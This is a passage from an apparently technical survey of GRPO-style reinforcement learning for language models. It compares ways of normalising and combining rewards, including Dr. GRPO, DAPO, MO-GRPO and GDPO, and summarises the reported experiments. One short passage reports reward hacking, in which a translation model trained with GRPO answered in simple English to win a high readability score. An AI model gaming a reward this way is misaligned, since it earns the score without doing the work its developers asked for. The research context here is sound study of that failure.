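If every response in a group gets the same score, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update except any KL penalty, whether the responses were all correct or all incorrect. Removing the division by $\sigma$ does not help, because the numerator is already zero. Implementations that keep the division add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing zero by zero.

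If each response succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, this probability is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of problems in Big-Math would yield no update with groups of eight, and 17% would yield no update even with groups of 64. Llama-3.1-8B's 64 attempts all failed or all succeeded on 11.2% of the problems, so larger groups would probably help little with those.

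Similar waste occurs in real training. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports a GRPO run in which 234 of 600 groups (39%) had uniform rewards, even though each group had sixteen responses. If every response had succeeded at the overall average rate, under 2% of groups would have had uniform rewards. Most of the uniform groups came from problems that were too easy or too hard for the model, and the trainer still had to generate their responses.

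Reward models rarely give exact ties, but dividing by the group's spread can magnify tiny differences between scores. Suppose four responses score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. GRPO gives the last one an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, exactly as it would for scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The difference of 0.01 may be just noise in the reward model.

### The case for removing the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued for removing two divisions from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". One is the division by the group's standard deviation. They accept that normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but point out that it is usually done over a whole batch, which doesn't change the prompts' relative weights.

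The other is the division by the response's length, $1/|y_i|$ in the objective. If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, each token of the short one gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one only −0.001. The policy can thus reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. For correct responses, the bias favours short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

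This mattered because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, had written longer and longer responses during training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on MATH questions with a right-or-wrong reward. Under GRPO, responses kept growing even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO they stopped growing, and on five benchmarks the wrong answers were much shorter while accuracy was about the same. With Dr. GRPO and 27 hours on eight GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school maths competition. That was a record for its size at the time, but the result doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed.

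The comparison with GRPO changed both divisions at once, and its clearest result, shorter wrong answers, is expected from changing the length term, so it is weak evidence about the standard deviation. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the two divisions one after the other on a model with about a billion parameters. After 80 training steps, ordinary GRPO solved 52.6% of GSM8K problems. Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% with one random seed and 54.4% with another, so its average lead was smaller than the difference between its seeds.

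The evidence on dividing by response length also varies by model. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) links this division to unstable training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses to the same prompt vary widely in length. Training was stable on a model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning and whose responses varied less in length.

### The case for keeping it

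Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. A gradient step that is too long for the curvature of the objective can overshoot, so a standard rule sets the step size in inverse proportion to the curvature. For one prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, they prove that the curvature is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability of success. This bound is small when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, and largest in between, so the trainer can take longer steps on prompts at either extreme.

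The division is by $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$ because the curvature can grow during the step itself. Ge and colleagues show that within a distance proportional to $\sigma$, the curvature stays below a constant times $\sigma$, which matches GRPO's division by $\sigma$. Their convergence guarantee for GRPO is better than the one for the undivided update if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. A prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80% has a standard deviation of exactly 0.4, so the condition fails only if most prompts stay close to a 50% success rate.

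The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct response per prompt, and prompts so unrelated that training on one does not affect the others. The last assumption does not hold for real models, though Ge and colleagues measured gradients from different prompts and found them nearly perpendicular for much of training. In their experiments on GSM8K and MATH with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than not dividing or dividing by one number for the whole batch. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when success rates differed most between prompts, and were largest on harder prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

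Neither side has shown a large effect on accuracy. The theory suggests the choice depends on the aim. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives more weight to prompts the model can barely solve, which may be worthwhile if those are the ones that matter, but it gives the same extra weight to prompts the model has nearly mastered. The case for leaving the division out is simpler for a developer who wants the highest average success rate.

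### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

Three other well-known variants change different parts of GRPO. DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation) samples more prompts to replace groups whose responses all have the same score. It also raises the clip's upper limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and averages the loss over all tokens together instead of within each response first. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token, and clips whole responses. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this clips far more tokens than GRPO does and makes the length bias more harmful. CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation) limits the size of the ratio but still lets every token contribute to the gradient, whereas PPO's clip gives some tokens no gradient. All three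 variants start from one total reward per response, so none of them changes how a developer combines several rewards. The survey by Shen and colleagues also treats combining rewards separately from clipping and ratio rules.

Bay and Yearick describe GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO as three ways of using the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. This is accurate for GRPO and Dr. GRPO, whose updates differ only in whether the multiplier is $\sigma$ or $\sigma^2$. DAPO fits less well because it still divides by $\sigma$, as GRPO does. The groups it discards would have contributed nothing, so discarding them changes how many useful groups are in a batch but not how the trainer uses each one. A developer could combine DAPO's sampling with either multiplier. The analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards and leaves out clipping and length.

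### Sharpening answers the model already favours

A higher success rate can mean that the policy has learned to solve new problems, or only that it gives its most common answer more consistently. *DeepSeekMath* suggested the second explanation in 2024. GRPO improved accuracy when the model took a majority vote over several answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was correct. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, November 2026) measured this in more detail by sorting a model's errors according to what would remove them.

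Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 GRPO steps on MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. Fan measured the basic error rate at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which controls how random the choice of each token is, then lowered the temperature to 0.6 and sampled sixteen answers per problem. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all answers.

| Kind of error | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
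|---|---|---|
| Lowering the temperature removes it | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| A majority vote over 16 answers removes it | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| The vote fails, but a correct answer is among the 16 | 15.6 | 16.8 |
| None of the 16 answers is correct | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| All errors | 61.2 | 48.6 |

The whole improvement came from removing errors that a lower temperature or a vote would have removed without any training. On a harder set of competition problems, the share solved at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 56.7% to 53.7%. *Sharpen Without Search* similarly found that GRPO did not change the chance of a correct answer in four attempts on AIME problems.

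Two other models improved for different reasons, which also had little to do with learning new mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 9.4% to 63.4% in 25 steps, mostly because it stopped repeating the question. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 gained up to 5.5 points, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when Fan forced both the trained and untrained versions to answer at the length limit.

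Fan traces the sharpening to the objective itself. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the policy's final answer is $a$, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. The success rate can be split as follows:

$$q(a^*) = \Big[q(a^*) - \tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2\Big] + \tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The part in brackets is half the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. The score is highest on average when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. The remaining term is half the chance that two responses agree, so it grows as the policy concentrates on any one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

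This does no harm on a single problem, because the policy does best by always giving the correct answer. It does harm when the model cannot yet tell apart problems with different answers. Suppose the correct answer is A for 70% of them and B for 30%. A policy that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time succeeds with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, while one that always answers A succeeds with probability 0.7. Training on average success therefore pushes the policy towards always answering A. Once the policy never produces B, the trainer has no correct answers to reinforce on the other 30%, even if the model later becomes able to tell the two kinds apart.

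Removing the division by the standard deviation does not prevent this. Fan simulated a policy that learned its general habits faster than the differences between problems. Among problems where the correct answer started in the minority, GRPO nearly eliminated that answer in 21% of cases and Dr. GRPO in 25%. A method that lowers a response's reward when other responses in the group give the same answer reduced this share to zero, but Fan has tested it only in simulation.

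The evidence from real models is narrower than the theory. The increase from 15.6% to 16.8% in the table amounts to about six problems out of 500, which could be chance. The training run was also short and the model was small, so the result is weak evidence of what much longer training can do for a large model.

### Adding the rewards first

GRPO needs one reward per response. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developers with several rewards usually just add them up and apply GRPO to the total:

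$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

In the four-answer example with both weights at 1, the totals are 8, 7, 5 and 3, and their mean is 5.75. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 14.75, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{14.75/4} \approx 1.92$.

| Answer | Total | No division (Dr. GRPO) | From helpfulness | From safety | GRPO |
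|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2.25 | +1.56 | −0.39 | +1.17 |
| B | 7 | +1.25 | +0.52 | +0.13 | +0.65 |
| C | 5 | −0.75 | −0.52 | +0.13 | −0.39 |
| D | 3 | −2.75 | −1.56 | +0.13 | −1.43 |

The third-to-last and second-to-last columns show the parts of GRPO's advantage due to each reward. Some implementations divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which would shrink all four GRPO advantages by 13% and change nothing else.

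Answer A, which produces toxic gas, again gets the strongest reinforcement. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same positive number cannot change their order or signs, so A's advantage turns negative only when the safety weight exceeds 4, as under RLOO.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect of the weights nonlinear, unlike in RLOO, because each weight also changes the standard deviation. Raising the safety weight from 1 to 2 more than doubles safety's contribution to A's advantage, from −0.39 to −0.90, because A scores badly on safety but well on the other reward, and the higher safety weight brings the totals closer together. At very large weights the effect levels off. With a safety weight of 100, A's advantage is −72 without the division but only −1.73 with it, and no weight can push it lower. This limit protects training from one huge penalty, but it also prevents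 a developer from making an unsafe answer count for more by raising the weight further.

The division also affects how prompts with different mixtures of rewards compare, and removing it can do harm in this respect. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GRPO without the division improved as much on correctness as their method, GDPO, but failed to learn the required format.

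A likely reason is that the format reward has most influence when all responses in a group are equally correct. If one of four such responses has the right format, its advantage without the division is +0.75. If instead one response scores 3 for correctness and the other three score −3, its advantage is +4.5. With the division, GRPO gives the better response +1.73 in both cases, so a difference in format alone counts as much as a difference in correctness alone. But when both rewards vary within a group, as in the example of the blocked drain, the reward with the wider range still mostly determines the advantage. The division also discards information about how each reward contributed to the total, which is why MO-GRPO and GDPO normalise each reward separately before adding them.

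## MO-GRPO and GDPO, which normalise each reward separately

Multi-objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), published in September 2025, and group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), published in January 2026, normalise each reward within the group before adding the results. GRPO adds the rewards first and then normalises the total, which lets a reward with widely spread scores dominate one whose scores vary little.

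### How summing weights the rewards

Let $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within a group. If reward $k$ were the only reward, GRPO would give response $i$ the advantage

$$z_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

With several rewards, GRPO normalises the weighted sum. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the totals, then

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sigma} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma}\; z_{k,i}.$$

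GRPO's advantage is already a weighted sum of separately normalised advantages, but the weight on each reward is proportional to its spread in the group. A reward that hardly varies among the responses has little influence, however important it is. The spreads differ from group to group, so the weights change from prompt to prompt.

In the four-answer example, the standard deviations are 2.24 for helpfulness, 0.43 for safety and 1.92 for the total. When the developer sets both weights to 1, the effective weights are 1.16 and 0.23, so helpfulness counts about five times as much as safety.

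The standard deviation of the total also depends on whether the rewards agree. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, write it out with the usual formula for the variance of a sum:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_k w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<l} w_k w_l\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_l)$$

When two rewards rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, which increases $\sigma$ and shrinks every advantage in the group, while conflicting rewards have a negative covariance and make the advantages larger. In the four-answer example, helpfulness and safety have a covariance of −0.75, which makes all four GRPO advantages 19% larger than if the rewards were uncorrelated. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the rewards almost cancel. The totals are then nearly equal, so GRPO divides by a number close to zero, and noise in the scores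 can produce large advantages.

### MO-GRPO

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *MO-GRPO*, using translation from English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, is a network that compares a translation with a reference. The other, jReadability, estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read, and its scores were more spread out than BLEURT's throughout training. It can also give very high scores to text that contains no Japanese. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO learned to answer in simple English, and one of these answers scored 0.99 for readability. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the scorer was meant to measure.

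MO-GRPO replaces all the effective weights with 1:

$$\hat A_i = \sum_k z_{k,i}$$

Ichihara and colleagues justify this by calculating how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage in a very large group. Under GRPO with unit weights, the correlation for reward $k$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma\,\sigma_k},$$

where $X_k$ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. Under MO-GRPO it is

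$$\frac{1 + Z_k}{\sqrt{K + Y}},$$

where $Z_k$ is the sum of reward $k$'s correlations with the other rewards and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_k$. The spreads no longer appear. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage.

The same formulas apply to a small group when they use that group's own statistics. In the four-answer example, GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 0.99 with helpfulness and −0.68 with safety, even though the developer gave safety a positive weight. MO-GRPO's advantage has a correlation of 0.34 with each reward.

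The correlations are always equal for two rewards but can differ for three or more. If two scorers always agree and a third is uncorrelated with them, the correlations are 0.89 for each of the first two and 0.45 for the third, because the duplicated reward is counted twice. Normalising the rewards corrects for differences in spread but not for overlap between scorers.

MO-GRPO's advantages also stay the same if a developer changes a reward's units. Scoring helpfulness from 0 to 100 raised the unsafe answer's RLOO advantage to +39, but it would not change that answer's MO-GRPO advantage.

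### The four-answer example

MO-GRPO adds each answer's two normalised scores to get the answer's advantage. GDPO computes the same sums, then divides them all by a common factor.

| Answer | Helpfulness, normalised | Safety, normalised | MO-GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.34 | −1.73 | −0.39 | +1.17 |
| B | +0.45 | +0.58 | +1.02 | +0.65 |
| C | −0.45 | +0.58 | +0.13 | −0.39 |
| D | −1.34 | +0.58 | −0.76 | −1.43 |

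Training now makes answer A, whose advice produces toxic gas, less likely. It most strongly reinforces B, the most helpful safe answer. But it discourages D, which is safe but unhelpful, about twice as strongly as it discourages A.

Separate normalisation has the same effect here as multiplying the safety score by 5.16, the ratio of the two standard deviations, before adding. Under GRPO, A's advantage turns negative at a weight of 4 and A drops to last place at a weight of 6, so separate normalisation gives A a negative advantage but doesn't put it last. A developer who wants A to come last can multiply the normalised safety score by anything above 1.16. These thresholds depend on how the scores vary within this group.

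### What MO-GRPO's experiments found

Ichihara and colleagues first compared GRPO and MO-GRPO on an artificial problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards. On average, all three rewards favour the same actions, so there is no trade-off between them, but their random noise has standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. With eight samples per group, GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. GRPO gave most of the weight to the reward that varied most, and nearly all of that variation was noise.

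For translation, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's output with that of the same model before training. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Model and target language | GRPO | GRPO without the division | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina 2.2 3B, Japanese | 66.0 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Japanese | 53.0 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 35.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 |
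| Qwen2.5-3B, Chinese | 53.9 | 62.4 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Chinese | 33.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |

MO-GRPO won every comparison. The judge preferred the trained Qwen model's Japanese translations 88.8% of the time, even though the model's two Japanese scores hardly changed during MO-GRPO training (BLEURT stayed at 0.67 and readability went from 0.66 to 0.67). Either the translations improved in a way neither reward measured, or the judge responded to something irrelevant. No human raters checked the translations.

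Much of MO-GRPO's gain came from avoiding one faulty scorer. When Llama was trained to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs under GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% under MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language. This cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty. Fixing the reward worked almost as well as changing the algorithm, but it requires a developer to notice the flaw.

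Normalising for every prompt may not be necessary either. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older translation data, and kept them fixed throughout training. This also prevented reward hacking and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. They conclude that scaling the rewards sensibly matters more than normalising them within each group, though they warn that fixed values may not suit some kinds of text. For example, Llama's average readability score was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

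The instruction-following results are harder to interpret. One reward came from a reward model that tends to favour long answers, and the other favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Under MO-GRPO the scores were 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two equally important rewards conflict, but the untrained model had nearly the same scores.

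AW-GRPO, a different method with a similar name, still normalises the summed reward but reduces the weight of any reward that is rising quickly (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025, *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*).

### GDPO's batch step

Liu, Dong and colleagues, a team at the chip company NVIDIA, introduced GDPO in a paper that ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, accepted. GDPO adds the separately normalised rewards, with weights if the developer wants them, and then applies batch normalisation of advantages:

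$$S_i = \sum_k w_k\, z_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \varepsilon}$$

As in the group version of REINFORCE++, the batch mean is zero, so the second step only divides. *MemCalib* (2026), which uses GDPO as a baseline for training agents to use memory, therefore writes the step as division by the root mean square of $S$. This step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. With equal weights, MO-GRPO and GDPO differ only in this step, so their advantages are proportional within a batch.

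The batch step matters because the spread of $S$ grows as rewards are added. For $K$ uncorrelated rewards with unit weights, the standard deviation of $S$ is $\sqrt K$, so without the step, nine rewards would make the advantages three times as large as one reward would. This would strengthen the rewards relative to any KL penalty. GDPO uses the step to keep the overall size constant. Liu and colleagues also report that training occasionally failed to converge without it.

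A reward's weight affects the advantage only if it is applied after normalisation, as in NVIDIA's published code. Applied earlier, it would multiply both the reward's deviations from the mean and its standard deviation, and so cancel out. MO-GRPO has no weights, but Ichihara and colleagues suggest adding them when one objective matters more than another.

### The collapse argument

Liu and colleagues propose GDPO because GRPO discards information about the rewards. With two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If they are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the second answer now earns both rewards instead of one. They call this reward collapse.

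Before the batch step, GDPO's advantages are ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. The batch step divides both by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. These figures are calculated with the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ would give ±1 and ±2.

It is reasonable for a win on both rewards to produce a larger update than a win on one. But Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce, and treat a higher count as a more precise training signal. The count is a poor measure of the signal's quality, because adding a little random noise to every reward would make nearly all the advantages distinct and teach the policy nothing. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also has a slightly higher count than ordinary GRPO and distinguishes the two cases above (±0.5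 and ±1), but it did worse in the tool-calling experiment.

The argument also applies to responses with equal totals. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, prove that GRPO treats two reward vectors with the same weighted sum identically if the rest of the group stays the same. This is a defect only if the weighted sum poorly reflects what the developer wants. A developer who weights correctness and brevity equally has made a correct long answer worth as much as a brief wrong one, so treating them the same follows the developer's stated preference.

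GDPO does not always break such ties. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses score 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's are also all zero, contrary to what Liu and colleagues say. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the two normalised scores are opposites and sum to zero for every response. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response in the group.

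When only some responses in a group have the same total reward, GDPO favours those that do better on the reward with the smaller standard deviation in the group. Suppose that, of four answers to an easy question, two are correct but long, one is brief but wrong, and one is long and wrong. With one point for correctness and one for brevity, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives the first three answers +0.58 each. Separate normalisation gives the two correct answers +0.42 and the brief wrong one +0.73, because only one answer is brief while two are correct, so the brevity reward has the smaller standard deviation. On a harder question with one correct answer and two brief ones, the correct answer would score higher. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, construct a similar case, in which GDPO prefers the less correct of two responses that GRPO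 ranks equally.

### Weights that change with the prompt

Within one group, normalising the rewards separately gives a weighted sum in which each weight is divided by that reward's standard deviation. The trade-off between rewards therefore depends on which responses the policy sampled. GRPO also rescales each prompt's advantages, but it keeps the developer's trade-off within each prompt.

Suppose the answers about the drain had scored 6.0, 5.9, 5.9 and 5.9 for helpfulness, and the first was again the only unsafe one. The totals would be 6.0, 6.9, 6.9 and 6.9, and GRPO would give the unsafe answer an advantage of −1.73. With separate normalisation, its 0.1 lead in helpfulness exactly cancels its failure on safety, so all four advantages are zero. A point of safety is worth a tenth of a point of helpfulness in this group, whereas it was worth more than five points of helpfulness in the original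 example.

The constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator does little to prevent this. It ensures that a reward has an advantage of zero when it is identical across the group, but NVIDIA's code sets it to 0.0001, far below the standard deviation of these helpfulness scores, which is 0.04. When a reward model's scores differ only by noise, separate normalisation can give that noise as much weight as a real difference in another reward.

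Wang and colleagues point out that separate normalisation also preserves the influence of a reward that the policy already earns on almost every response. Suppose that half of a group of sixteen responses are correct and that only one response, a correct one, is too long. With equal weights, the long correct response has the same total reward as a short wrong one, so GRPO gives both an advantage of −0.88. Separate normalisation gives the long correct response −2.87 and each short wrong response −0.74. A single violation in a group therefore lowers the correct response's advantage far more than the developer's equal weights imply.

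For rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, it is possible to say what separate normalisation maximises. Each normalised reward follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, as a single reward does under GRPO, so MO-GRPO maximises

$$\sum_k 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_k$ is the probability that a response earns reward $k$. This is a coherent aim, but it differs from maximising the weighted sum of average rewards. GRPO's difficulty bias now also operates between rewards, so a point of compliance with a length limit gained at 98% counts for more than a point of accuracy gained at 50%.

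Normalising each reward separately also removes any priorities a developer has built into the reward scales. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to planning safe trajectories, argues that even dividing the summed reward by its standard deviation can distort training when the scales encode priorities. GRPO still preserves the rewards' relative scales within a group. Under GDPO, a developer who deliberately made one penalty ten times as large must express that priority again as a weight.

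The size of the combined advantage depends on the correlation between the rewards. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$ within a group, the sum of the normalised rewards has standard deviation $\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}$. This is 2 when the rewards are perfectly correlated and 0.67 in the four-answer example, where $\rho = -0.77$. GDPO's batch step preserves these differences between groups, so prompts on which the rewards are negatively correlated tend to produce smaller updates than prompts on which they are positively correlated. GRPO instead gives the advantages the same standard deviation in every group with unequal totals.

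### GDPO's own experiments

In the tool-calling experiment, GRPO without the division failed to learn the required format. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with groups of four responses. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
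|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points on accuracy (40.9% against 39.2%) and 0.6 points on format. These results fit the identity better than the collapse argument. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so format has little influence on their sum whenever both vary.

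The mathematics experiments used two rewards with the same range: 1 for a correct answer, and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with sixteen responses per problem. They also used several of DAPO's techniques, including its resampling of groups whose responses all scored the same. The results below are for the 2024 AIME competition.

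| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, GDPO (%) | Too long, GRPO (%) | Too long, GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Before training, between 71% and 92% of responses exceeded the length limit. Both methods shortened the responses, but neither made any of the models more accurate on AIME than it was before training. GDPO lost less accuracy than the other method. Its lead of 6.3 points on the smallest model corresponds to about two of the competition's thirty problems.

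Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. GRPO was ahead on two benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1-7B (94.1% against 93.9% on MATH, for instance) and on two with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but never by more than 0.9 points. GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen comparisons.

The consistent result on length is expected given the weights. Both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps. After that, violations were rare, and GDPO penalised each one heavily. GDPO's higher accuracy is harder to explain by the weights. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps while GDPO's kept rising, so part of the accuracy gap may come from GRPO becoming unstable late in training.

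Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems. One setup had two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for brevity that only fully correct programs could earn. In this setup, GDPO's pass rates on four benchmarks were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's, with similar lengths. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points, and GRPO was slightly ahead on two benchmarks. GDPO did better on the other two objectives, with 2.7 to 4.1 points fewer overlong responses and 0.7 to 2.0 points fewer programs with errors.

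### Comparisons by other researchers

Ye and colleagues at Apple found a much larger benefit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and language quality, all on continuous scales. With separate normalisation and the batch step, the model's score on DCScore, which checks the individual claims in a caption, rose from 43.3 to 52.0. When they instead summed the rewards and normalised the total, the score fell from 43.3 to 38.0 and the captions became shorter. Two other caption benchmarks showed the same pattern. This is the clearest outside evidence for normalising rewards separately, although it is one ablation on one model.

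Two other teams used GDPO as a baseline for their own methods and found smaller differences. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduced PRISM in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* and trained models on science questions with rewards for correctness and format. Hu, Jing and colleagues trained coding models with seven weighted rewards. The table gives each team's overall score.

| Task | Model | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
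|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.44 | 44.96 |
| Science questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.18 | 63.30 |
| Science questions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.71 | 68.01 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.29 | 43.41 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.28 | 48.88 |

GDPO clearly leads in two of the seven rows, and the gap in the other five is less than a point either way.

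The science results may not test GDPO as NVIDIA defined it. Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO divides the summed advantages by their standard deviation within the group, not the batch. In the case with two answers and two rewards, this turns ±1.41 back into ±0.71, so a win on both rewards again counts the same as a win on one. If their code follows the formula, the comparison tests separate normalisation without the distinction that Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to preserve.

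Even so, Liang and colleagues found that their version of GDPO greatly improved formatting in tool calling. A 3-billion-parameter model produced the correct format 93.8% of the time with it and 64.4% with GRPO on the summed rewards. Accuracy on the leaderboard's own measure rose only from 51.3% to 52.1%. On helpfulness and safety, scored by reward models, the two methods were nearly equal on all three datasets, averaging 3.20 and 3.26 on one, 3.53 for both on another, and 5.56 and 5.57 on the third.

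Hu, Jing and colleagues propose a different correction, CorrGRPO, which keeps the summed reward and changes only what GRPO divides by. They replace the covariances in $\sigma^2$ with correlations, so a reward's scale no longer affects the denominator. This changes the size of each group's update but keeps GRPO's ranking of the responses within the group. CorrGRPO averaged 28.05, 36.39, 45.56 and 51.49 on the four coding models, higher than both GRPO and GDPO on each. At least on this task, adjusting how much each prompt counts helped more than balancing the rewards within it. CorrGRPO would not help with the drain, because answer A would still receive the largest advantage.

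*What Broke & Why* gives the least favourable report of GDPO. None of the four variants it tried beat a baseline in which the other rewards depended on correctness. The author thinks that normalising every reward diluted the correctness signal. One run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the failures are weak evidence against the method. The explanation is still consistent with the theorem of Ichihara and colleagues. The first variant used five rewards, and if five rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage.

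## DVAO and other methods that change reward weights during training

With GRPO or GDPO, a developer chooses the reward weights before training and keeps them fixed. Other methods recompute the weights during training from statistics of the current rewards or gradients. The main ones are dynamic reward weighting (September 2025), DVAO (dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimisation, May 2026) and SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting, June 2026).

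### Why fixed weights can fail

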